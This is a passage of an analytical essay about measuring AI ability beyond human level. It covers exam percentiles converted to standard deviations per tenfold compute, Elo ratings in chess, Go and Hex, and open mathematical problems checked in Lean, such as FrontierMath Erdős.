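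The same AI can also rank very differently depending on the people it competes with. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of the o1 model built for programming contests. It reached the 98th percentile on Codeforces, a website whose contests anyone can enter, and the 49th at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where countries send their best school students. The two results are about 2 SDs apart, though the problems and rules also differed.

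Greenblatt admits mixing these groups, for example by using the spread among SAT takers to estimate the spread within a profession, but doubts that this matters much next to the other errors. It could matter a lot, since the same two models were 0.5 SDs apart on the SAT and 3.8 SDs apart on the surgeons' exam. However, some of that difference may exist because GPT-4 improved more at medicine than at the skills the SAT tests.

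Even the wording of the instructions can change a model's score by most of an SD. On the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, Martínez found that GPT-4 reached the 64th percentile of first-time takers when simply asked to answer the question, and the 87th when given detailed instructions and worked examples. That is a difference of 0.8 SDs. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, the same gain would require more than four times as much effective compute.

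### How much compute separated the models

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute. Greenblatt starts from an outside estimate that the original GPT-3.5 used about ten times less. GPT-3.5 cost about 20 times less per token (a short piece of text), so it was probably about ten times smaller and trained for about as long. Smaller models learn more slowly from extra training than larger ones, so the effective compute gap was probably somewhat more than tenfold. The LSAT result would be 1.7 SDs per OOM if the gap was fivefold, and 0.6 if it was a hundredfold.

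Newer models differ in their training methods as well as their size, so comparing them requires an estimate of how fast the methods improved. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60-fold a year (1.76 orders of magnitude), based on how quickly later models reach an existing level of ability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

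Suppose models gain one standard deviation (SD) a year, while better hardware and more spending together multiply compute by 3.75 a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows by 1.05 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, and models gain 0.95 SDs per OOM. If methods improve sixtyfold, effective compute grows by 2.35 OOMs a year, and the gain is 0.43 SDs per OOM. The sixtyfold figure is for catching up to the frontier, which may well be faster than improvement at the frontier, so the lower estimate is probably an extreme case.

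The exam results also reflect a different kind of progress from the one Greenblatt forecasts. GPT-4 was more able than GPT-3.5 but much more expensive to run, whereas his forecast assumes that each OOM also makes models cheaper and faster. Better algorithms might provide all of this at once, since some discoveries make models cheaper without making them smarter. But comparing a small model with a large one can't show whether they do.

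### Reasoning models

Greenblatt also uses three reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. OpenAI tested them on simulated Codeforces contests, using only contests held after the models' training data ended.

| Model | Codeforces rating | Percentile | SDs from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 808 | 11th | −1.2 |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62nd | 0.3 |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th | 1.2 |
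| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8th | 2.9 |

Greenblatt describes each reasoning model as about 1 SD better than the last. The percentiles give a gain of 0.9 SDs from o1-preview to o1 and about 1.65 from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks o1 plausibly used more compute than o1-preview by a similar factor. If so, the total gain is about 2.6 SDs over two tenfold increases in compute, or about 1.3 SDs per tenfold increase. Greenblatt also reports gains of about 1 SD per model on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, but doesn't show the calculation.

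These tenfold increases are only in the compute used for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the stage where a model learns to predict text. They are different from the tenfold increases that separate GPT-3.5 from GPT-4. If reinforcement learning uses a small part of the total compute, a tenfold increase in it barely changes the total.

For example, suppose o1-preview, o1 and o3 all had the same pretraining, and o3's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pretraining. Then o1's total compute was 1.1 times the pretraining compute and o3's was 2 times, an increase of only 0.26 OOMs. The same 1.65 SD gain would be 6.4 SDs per OOM, and the gain from o1-preview to o1 would be about 25 SDs per OOM.

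Nobody would forecast 25 SDs from the next OOM of total compute, because the developers were scaling up a new method that had been using very little compute, and scaling it further becomes expensive once it takes up half the budget. Greenblatt reasonably counts only reinforcement learning for contest programming, where it probably produced most of the gain. But this makes the match with GPT-4's figure of 1 SD per OOM less impressive, because the two calculations divide by different measures of compute. *METR Time Horizons* concludes more broadly that AI ability depends less on compute than people had believed, since companies can find new methods that use only a fraction of it.

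Effective compute is supposed to solve this problem. Epoch AI estimated it for o1 by fitting a curve of score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's older models, then using the curve to find how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much, although o1 probably used less than 20 percent more compute than GPT-4o. On Codeforces, o1 was 2.5 SDs above GPT-4o, so a ninefold gain in effective compute would mean 2.6 SDs per tenfold increase.

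That figure combines a gain on programming contests with a compute estimate from science questions, but reasoning training helps much more on some tasks than on others. Epoch AI found practically no improvement from this training on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked. Using the same benchmark for both numbers would be circular, because the effective compute would come from the score itself, and dividing the gain by it would only recover the slope of the curve for the older models.

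Some of the gain also comes from running the model for longer. In Epoch AI's comparison of two Claude models, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Without extra training, OpenAI's o1-ioi rose from the 93rd percentile on Codeforces to the 98th, a gain of 0.6 SDs, when it generated many solutions and used a selection procedure to choose which to submit.

The Codeforces ratings also provide a rare check on the normal curve. o1-preview was rated 450 points higher than GPT-4o, and o1 was rated 415 points higher than o1-preview. Converting the percentiles into SDs turns those gains into 1.5 and 0.9, which makes the upper part of the range look more compressed than it does in the ratings. Ratings come from contest results and don't have to follow a normal curve, and evidently they don't here.

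Greenblatt considers an alternative that doesn't use the normal curve, in which each OOM improves a system's rank among professionals about twentyfold. On Codeforces, 38 percent of people ranked above o1-preview, 11 percent above o1, and 0.2 percent above o3, so rank improved 3.5-fold and then 55-fold. Greenblatt points out that the steps are much more even in SDs. However, the rank rule is only meant for systems already in about the top quarter of people, and o1-preview wasn't.

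### The number of people tested

All of these conversions stop working once the AI outscores the best person who took the test. If N people took it, the highest percentile the AI can reach while someone still scores above it is 1 − 1/N.

| People tested | Highest percentile with one person ahead | SDs above the median |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 97.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 99 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 3.1 |
| 1 million | 99.9999 | 4.8 |
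| 8 billion | 99.99999999 | 6.3 |

Testing more people extends the measurable range slowly. Going from 100 people to 1,000 adds about 0.8 SDs, while a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1.2 SDs, if that figure is right. To follow a system from 3.1 SDs to 4.3, testers would need about 110,000 people instead of 1,000. Even a test of everyone alive would reach only 6.3 SDs, and Greenblatt's forecast for the first year of automated AI research ends at about 11 SDs.

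The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories, shows how soon AI models can outscore nearly all the experts in a small sample. In 2023, GPT-4 Turbo got 16.8 percent of the questions right, which put it at the 43rd percentile of the expert virologists who took the test. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 got 43.8 percent right, which put it at the 94th percentile, 1.7 SDs higher.

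The comparison group seems to have been about 36 experts, because the models' percentiles (61st, 69th, 75th, 89th and, for o3, 94th) match outscoring 22, 25, 27, 32 and 34 people out of 36. If so, only two experts scored higher than o3. A model that outscored one of them would be 1.9 SDs above the median, and a model that outscored both could not be placed on the scale.

From Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 to o3, the best models gained about 1.1 standard deviations a year on this test. At that rate, passing one more expert would take about four months. The score could keep rising for much longer, since o3 got more than half of the questions wrong.

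Small samples also make the percentiles uncertain even before a system beats every expert in the sample. If a system beats 34 of 36 randomly chosen experts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its percentile among all such experts runs from the 81st to the 99th, or from 0.9 to 2.5 SDs. That range is nearly as wide as the whole gain since GPT-4 Turbo. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the rate of 1.1 SDs a year is about 1.1 SDs per OOM. This agrees with the exams, but the agreement could easily be luck.

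### What brain size suggests

People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests on average, and Greenblatt uses this to make an estimate that doesn't involve AI. Greenblatt assumes that a brain one SD larger than average has about 12 percent more volume, and that people with brains that size have IQs about 0.3 SDs above average.

If each SD multiplies brain volume by 1.12, a brain with ten times the average volume would be about 20 SDs larger than average. At 0.3 SDs of IQ per SD of volume, that would add about 6 SDs of IQ. If brain volume corresponds to training compute, each tenfold increase in compute would also add about 6 SDs, five times Greenblatt's overall guess.

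But brain volume may correspond better to the size of an AI model. Developers usually increase a model's size and its training data together, so ten times the compute makes the model only about three times larger, or half an order of magnitude. This lowers the estimate to 3 standard deviations.

Larger brains might also have more connections per neuron. If the number of connections grows with the square of volume, a brain with 12 percent more volume has 25 percent more connections, and the estimate again falls from 6 SDs to 3. Greenblatt gives 5 SDs for a case halfway between this and simple proportion, with 19 percent more connections, but the same arithmetic gives about 4. Halving the 4 SDs to allow for training data gives 2, the bottom of the essay's 2-to-6 range.

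Greenblatt gives this comparison little weight, mainly because the early part of automated AI research would probably continue the trend in machine learning, where the gains have been smaller. The link between brain size and IQ may also exaggerate the effect of size itself, because ageing, and perhaps harmful mutations, shrink the brain and also lower IQ in other ways. But the estimate from this comparison could also be too low, because AI developers can add data as they add compute, whereas a larger brain doesn't come with more experience to learn from.

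A more basic problem is that the calculation extrapolates to a brain ten times normal size, when even a brain 3 SDs above average is only about 40 percent larger than normal. Still, Greenblatt guesses somewhat more than the 1 SD per OOM from exams because of the brain-size comparison and a rough estimate of 2 to 4 SDs per OOM from the Go program AlphaGo Zero.

### Estimates for newer models

Nobody seems to have published the same exam calculation for the models of 2026. The exams that worked for GPT-3.5 leave very little room for newer models to score higher. GPT-4 with image input scored 169 out of 170 on the GRE verbal test in 2023, so a much better model could gain only one more point. On Codeforces, only one person in 500 ranks above a model at the 99.8th percentile.

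IQ tests leave a little more room for scores to rise. TrackingAI, a project by Maxim Lott, gives AI models a set of IQ questions that it keeps off the internet so that models can't learn the answers in training. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in mid-2026. One SD is 15 IQ points, so scores rose 2.3 SDs in a little over two years, or about 1 SD per OOM if effective compute grew tenfold a year.

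That agrees with the older estimates, but an overall IQ is a poor summary of systems with such uneven abilities. An AI may solve one kind of puzzle almost perfectly and fail at another that people find equally hard, which lowers its total score until it has learned both. Its overall score could therefore rise more slowly than its ability at any single kind of puzzle. Human data are also sparse above an IQ of about 145 (3 SDs above average), which the best models would reach in late 2027 at the recent pace.

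## What do chess and Go show about progress past the best humans?

Programs passed the best human players in chess and Go years ago, and their ratings have kept rising. A chess program stronger than any human can still be rated by its games against other programs. No other field has such a clear record of measured progress above human level.

The ratings come from a system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed for human chess players. It predicts a player's score from the difference between two ratings:

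expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If A leads by 200 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or 0.32, and A should score 1/1.32, or 76 percent. If A leads by 400 points, the power of ten is 10^(−1), or 0.1, and A should score 91 percent, or odds of ten to one. Players gain rating points when they do better than predicted and lose them when they do worse.

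The Elo formula is the item response curve with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty. One unit of ability on that curve equals about 174 Elo points. The curve still flattens at large leads: a program that leads by 800 points scores 99 percent, and one that leads by 1,200 scores 99.9 percent. But when a program gets too strong for its opponents, the next good program can serve as a new opponent, so nobody has to write harder questions or know the right move.

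Elo ratings also allow comparisons between players who have never met. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, A should score 91 percent against C. Jones (2021) warns in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that this assumes strength carries over from one opponent to the next. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, so Elo ratings are meaningless there.

### If grandmasters had graded the moves

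Manheim asks what would have happened if chess had been a field without games to win. In 1970, the program Mac Hack VI played decently but couldn't compete with grandmasters. A sensible way to measure progress would have been to have grandmasters grade its moves, checking how often it found the best one and whether it avoided blunders. This would have worked for decades, ranking programs in roughly the right order.

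Grading engines by the moves grandmasters preferred would have started to fail in the late 1990s, because those moves weren't always the ones that won. An engine that found a better move would have lost marks. Ten years later, every serious engine was stronger than the grandmasters. Having grandmasters play against the engines wouldn't have helped much, since a grandmaster who keeps losing can't necessarily tell whether the engine is slightly or enormously better.

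Google DeepMind came close to running this experiment in Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. For comparison, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. The second network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. A test that counted agreement with professionals would therefore have ranked the weaker player higher. Manheim's graders might have done somewhat better, because an expert can sometimes recognise a good move that they wouldn't have played.

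### Five decades in chess, three in Go

The highest human chess rating is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014 and again in 2019. Carlsen still leads the world in December 2026, but at 2804, the lowest since November 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The engine Stockfish is rated about 3650 on the main list of CCRL, a volunteer group that plays engines against each other. At face value, that is 768 points above Carlsen's best, so Stockfish should score almost 99 percent against him at his peak.

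AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to get from beginner level to beyond the best human. The count starts in 1957 with a program rated around 800, although that rating comes from a chart with no stated source. It ends in 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one short match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall.

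By those figures, chess programs gained about 43 points a year until they reached the level of the best human. The top rating on the Swedish list then rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year. These ratings show no sign that progress slowed once the programs had passed every human they could learn from. This is probably the best evidence that progress need not stop at human level, though the later ratings come from games between engines and may not be on quite the same scale.

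AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance in Go, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). Programs were better than beginners by 1987 and reached the level of the best players in 2017. Progress was extremely fast at the end of that period.

| Program | Known for | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, October 2015 | 3144 |
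| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, March 2016 | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Trained for 40 days without human games | 5185 |

The ratings come from a tournament DeepMind held between its own programs and a few older ones. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master predicts a score of 87 percent, close to its 89–11 win in a separate 100-game match.

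Wider gaps in strength are harder to measure. An earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training, beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A program only about 600 Elo points stronger than its opponent would win all 100 games one time in 20, and a program 2,000 points stronger would do so nearly every time. Measuring the gap requires opponents of intermediate strength, just as putting two exams on the same scale requires students who get some questions right on both.

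Crossing the human range can also take less than a day. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, went from random moves to superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours of training. The 49 years in chess include decades of waiting for faster computers and better ideas, so they are a poor comparison for AlphaZero's training time.

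### What ten times the compute buys

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, though the Go results had much more scatter. The Deep Blue team had used a similar rule, 200 points, to plan its hardware. These estimates are for the compute a program uses to choose its moves, whereas the debate about takeoff is mostly about training compute.

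To convert the chess figure into human standard deviations (SDs), we need to know how widely human ratings are spread. In July 2015, the international chess federation listed 10,385 active players rated 2200 or above, including 44 rated 2700 or above. If the whole field has between 100,000 and a million players and ability follows a normal curve, the 500 points between those two ratings cover 1.6 to 2.1 SDs. One SD is then 240 to 310 points, so ten times the computing power added 0.8 to 1.0 SDs, close to the result of about 1 SD from exams.

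But better programs produced part of that gain, and effective compute has to include them. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tested old and new versions of Stockfish against each other with different amounts of thinking time. By its estimate, hardware produced 30 to 50 percent of recent progress and algorithms produced the rest. If that split held for the whole record, a tenfold increase in hardware alone would have added only 73 to 121 points. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would add the same number of points, or roughly 0.2 to 0.5 SDs.

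This is a rough estimate, because the split comes from fast games between versions of one engine. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power explains 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings. But hardware and algorithms improved together for sixty years, so a simple fit of ratings to hardware will also include much of the effect of better algorithms.

Jones's study of Hex is a cleaner experiment because it uses one method throughout and measures training compute. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Snapshots trained for the same board played 1,024 games against each other, and Jones recorded the best rating at each level of compute.

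At first the ratings stayed at the level of random play. Then they rose by 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until they reached perfect play. Jones could identify that point because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Progress in a game can therefore stop because no better play is possible. Each extra row and column added about 500 points between random and perfect play, and multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found a similar link between compute and ratings in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

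Whether a constant 500 Elo points per tenfold increase counts as steady progress depends on the unit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that Elo is the logarithm of another measure of strength. On that measure, each tenfold increase multiplies a Hex player's strength by about 18. Both descriptions predict exactly the same results, so Lewis's objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index also applies here, even though the data are much better.

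### One curve from AlphaGo Zero

Greenblatt's estimate of 2 to 4 SDs per OOM comes from a chart of AlphaGo Zero's rating during its three-day training run. By Greenblatt's reading, the program was rated 2400 after 15 hours, about level with the 1,000th best human, and 4000 after 40 hours, somewhat above the best human. If there are 100,000 to a million Go players, this is a gain of perhaps 1.9 SDs. Forty hours of training takes a little under three times as much compute as 15 hours, or 0.43 OOMs more, so the gain is just over 4 SDs per OOM.

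Greenblatt treats this as a guess and lowers it, mainly because it comes from one run. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a network as training goes on, which can produce a burst of improvement late in the run. The network may also have been the wrong size for its compute budget. The larger 40-day version seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. A fair estimate would compare separate runs, each with the best network size for its budget, but Greenblatt didn't have those figures. The original AlphaGo, which started from human games, also probably crossed the human range much more slowly.

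The Hex results show that a single run can be misleading. Each of Jones's runs followed an S-shaped curve, and the 500-point slope comes from the best results across all of them. A run that starts below the best results has to climb more steeply than they do to catch up. AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 points in 0.43 OOMs works out to about 3,750 per OOM, more than seven times the Hex slope. Go and Hex are different games, so this doesn't prove that the curve is too steep, but it is a good reason to take the bottom of Greenblatt's range more seriously than the top.

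Another question is whether to count the compute used in training, during play, or both. AlphaGo Zero looks ahead through many possible continuations before it moves. Without that search, the fully trained network had a rating of 3055, more than 2,000 points lower and slightly below AlphaGo Fan. Greenblatt suspects that the gain would be closer to 1 SD per OOM if the program couldn't search. In Hex, Jones found that ten times more training could replace about 15 times more compute during play.

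### How far ahead are the engines?

The 768-point gap between Stockfish and Carlsen is uncertain because people and engines mostly get their ratings in separate pools. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* states that engine ratings are based only on games between computers. The Swedish association calibrated its list with games against people in 2000, before engines had surpassed the best human players.

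The overall level of the ratings on a list is partly arbitrary. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one form of chess with shuffled starting positions and 3829 in another, but Stockfish's lead over a rival engine, Dragon 3.3, is 95 points on both lists. The difference between two engines' ratings can be meaningful even when neither rating can be compared with a human's.

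A contributor to the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* converts CCRL ratings to FIDE ratings by multiplying by 0.70 and adding 840. That would put Stockfish at about 3395 on the FIDE scale and cut its lead over Carlsen's peak rating from 768 points to 513. But this applies a rule of thumb far beyond the range of human ratings, and the same contributor calls extrapolation past the available data useless.

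The measured gap between a strong amateur and the top engines also depends on the choice of rating list. Kaufman, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, notes that two engine lists agree at around 3500 but differ by 200 to 250 points for engines of strong amateur strength, and attributes the difference to the software used to calculate each list's ratings.

More games between people and engines would help connect their rating scales, but games the engine nearly always wins add little information. Handicaps can make the contest closer. In 2014, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played two games against Stockfish 5 with a one-pawn advantage and still lost that part of the match 1.5–0.5. Measuring the gap well would take many such games, with handicaps of several sizes.

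Draws cause a different problem, which gets worse as play improves. They shrink the stronger player's Elo lead. In their first 100-game match, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64 percent, which gave AlphaZero a lead of only 100 Elo points. In January 2026, Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reported 27,000 games between a new Stockfish and other engines. The new Stockfish won 8,937, lost 1,358 and drew 62 percent, again a lead of about 100 points. Without the draws, its lead would be 327 points.

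If perfect chess leads to a draw, an engine that never makes a mistake would score 50 percent against one whose mistakes are never big enough to lose a game. Their ratings would be equal, even though the better engine might understand far more about chess. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that engines past a certain strength can already beat any human, so a person facing them wouldn't notice the difference either.

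Even in games without draws, a rating doesn't show why a player wins. Jones points out that the Hex results closely resemble a toy game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to their compute and the highest number wins. In that game, a player with twice the compute of its opponent wins two thirds of the time without understanding anything. Real Hex players obviously do more than draw random numbers, but their win rates alone can't show it. AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders only late in its training, although this capturing pattern is among the first things people learn in Go. A human and a program with the same rating may therefore know very different things.

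### Work without an opponent

The rules of chess determine the result of every game, but most work, such as planning research or diagnosing patients, has no comparable rules. A judge can pick the better of two answers, and Elo's formula can turn many such choices into ratings, but those ratings depend on the judge, just as Manheim's imaginary grades depended on the grandmasters.

Some work has a measurable outcome but no opponent. Manheim gives the example of self-driving cars, which we can compare with human drivers by counting accidents. But the cars have to keep to the speed limit, so we can't tell from the accident figures whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds, or whether they are slightly or vastly better drivers.

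In medicine, an AI's better answer may go untested because doctors don't recognise that it is better. If the AI recommends a drug that doctors believe is wrong for the patient, they will refuse to give it, and they will have no result from which to judge whether the AI was right.

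## How can ability be tested when no human has the answer?

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A test can therefore include questions no one has answered, provided there is a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the question, that may mean checking the answer by computer, running an experiment, or waiting a few months.

### Answers that a computer can check

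A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. Nobody had constructed one with 668 rows, but a computer can easily check a candidate by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited it to three people and Claude. The problem comes from the open-problems collection in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026), where every problem has its own checking program, called a verifier.

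Most open questions in mathematics require a proof that something is always true, rather than an object like this, and experts can check long proofs in ordinary prose only slowly. Mathematicians can avoid this by writing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He had found the proof, about 17 million lines long, with Claude. In the announcement, he admitted to presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

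*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how Lean's users certified the proof within a day. They first checked that the Lean statement was the Riemann hypothesis, which was fairly easy because the statement came from Lean's standard library, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was identical to the library's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, assuming standard set theory, never to accept a false proof.

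Mathematicians can now be practically certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't yet understand why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which also found no errors. It also provides a 265-page draft guide to the argument, which Rubinstein wrote with the help of AI. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen intermediate statements but doesn't fully prove any of them.

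When OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician must still confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

Purpose-built verifiers are less reliable than Lean. In July 2026, Epoch AI dropped two problems because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports an estimate that 10 to 40 percent of the problems in that collection have no solution of the required kind, so no system could solve them. Lean mostly avoids this difficulty, because a system can also get credit for proving that a conjecture is false.

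But a Lean test can understate mathematical ability, because a model must also write its argument in Lean after finding it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about distances between points. The argument took 18 pages of prose. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that wasn't yet in Lean's library.

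### Outcomes in the world

Forecasting questions have answers that nobody knows yet. A forecaster gives each event a probability, and once the outcome is clear, anyone can calculate the Brier score without an expert's judgment. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

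Luck limits how much we can learn from these scores. Suppose each event in a set had an 80 percent chance of happening, given everything anyone could have known. The best possible forecaster would say 80 percent every time and average a score of 0.16. A forecaster who always said 70 percent would average 0.17, and it would take about 250 independent questions to separate the two by 1.96 standard errors. If the weaker forecaster said 75 percent, it would take nearly 1,000. An AI system could therefore be close to perfect and look only slightly better than a good human. We also wouldn't know how close to perfect it was, because nobody knows the true chances.

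The accuracy of a new model's forecasts also can't be measured until the outcomes are known, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Some of their own questions run to 2050.

Laboratory tests of designed proteins give quicker answers. An AI system proposes a protein that should stick to a chosen target, a laboratory makes it, and an instrument measures whether it binds. Nobody has to know in advance which designs will work. If 10 percent of one system's designs bind and 20 percent of another's do, testing about 100 designs from each is enough to tell the systems apart. Once nearly all designs bind, the laboratory can measure how tightly they bind instead.

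However, a medicine has to do more than bind, and the later stages take much longer to test. Somebody also has to be willing to make the protein. If experts reject the most unusual designs beforehand, the experiment can't show that the AI was right about them. Manheim describes the same problem with drugs that doctors refuse to prescribe.

### Scores with no maximum

Some tests can keep measuring ability because a better result is always possible. On 25 November 2026, five days after Alpöge's announcement, a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, according to Rubinstein. The proof is about 220 times shorter than the original. Someone may well shorten it further, and nobody knows how short it can get.

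A record like this shows who is ahead, but not by how much. The first version may have contained a lot that was easy to remove, so cutting another 10 percent could take more skill than cutting the first 99 percent. Records on some problems in Epoch AI's collection have the same limitation. One problem is to find a curve with many rational points (points whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions), and beating the previous record by ten points could take either a small adjustment or a major discovery.

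Simulated businesses produce a score in money, which looks more like a proper unit. An AI system might run a virtual shop for a year, ordering stock and setting prices, and be ranked by what it has at the end. A business that grows by 1 percent a day will be about 38 times its original size after a year, while one that grows by 2 percent a day will be nearly 1,400 times its original size. The better manager is twice as good by daily growth and about 36 times as good by final wealth, and neither figure is obviously the right measure of ability. In a real simulation, growth would also slow as the shop ran out of customers, or the system might find a bug that gives it free money.

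Cost is another measure that can keep improving after systems start getting the answers right. In a test of research mathematics by the project First Proof, OpenAI's system cost $117 for ten problems in one round and $36 in the next. The lower price may reflect better reasoning, but also cheaper hardware or a company's decision to charge less.

### How much a solved problem reveals

When a system solves a problem that many people have tried and failed to solve, it has passed a level those people didn't reach. The item response curve gives a rough idea of how high that level might be. Suppose 1,000 equally able mathematicians each made a serious attempt at a problem and all failed. Each then very probably had less than a 0.3 percent chance of success, which puts the problem at least 5.8 units above their ability. An AI system with an even chance of solving it would also be at least 5.8 units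 above them. If only 100 had tried, the minimum would be 3.5 units.

These numbers are only lower limits, and they depend on generous assumptions. Mathematicians who learned the same methods tend to get stuck in the same places, so 1,000 attempts may amount to far fewer independent ones. Usually, nobody has recorded how many people tried or how hard they tried.

A single success doesn't show that the AI had an even chance, either. If a company tries 200 problems and solves one, its system may have had only a 0.5 percent chance on each. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the mathematician Terence Tao made this criticism in a 2026 lecture. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, so outsiders don't know the success rate. They often don't know the cost, how much people helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

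The last of these has caused an embarrassing mistake. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE, GPT-5 had found existing solutions. The problems had counted as open because Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of Erdős problems, didn't know about the papers that solved them.

FrontierMath Erdős, which Bloom helped create, tests AI systems on open problems under fixed conditions. Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and apparently difficult conjectures from the 652 problems still open in the catalogue. Each system gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human help. It must produce a Lean proof or disproof. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 and four other models solved none.

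Even this design shows little about how far apart the models are. A model that scores 0 out of 68 could have a true success rate as high as about 4 percent, and Astra scored 3 percent. The test can't separate systems that solve almost nothing, just as tests with known answers can't separate systems that get nearly everything right.

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. These raised the number of solved problems to five and cost over $220,000, including failed attempts.

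| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Bloom had judged each of these problems worthy of a paper in a high-level journal. Astra solved problem 74 on every attempt, one of which cost $47, but Epoch AI tried most of the 63 unsolved problems two to five times without success. Nobody could have ranked these problems beforehand by how difficult they would be for an AI.

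By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among over 700 proofs that OpenAI released at once. The 17 can't be compared directly with the 2 solved two months earlier, because the 2 came from one system with a fixed budget, while the 17 include solutions by anyone at any cost.

Published solutions can enter the training data of future models, so Epoch AI plans to remove the affected problems when it compares those models. This is sensible, but it makes the test harder, because the removed problems are the ones that turned out to be easiest. Suppose a new model could solve 20 of the original 68 problems, including all 17 on the October list. It would score 29 percent on the full list but only 6 percent on the 51 that remain.

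### Years open, and who did the work

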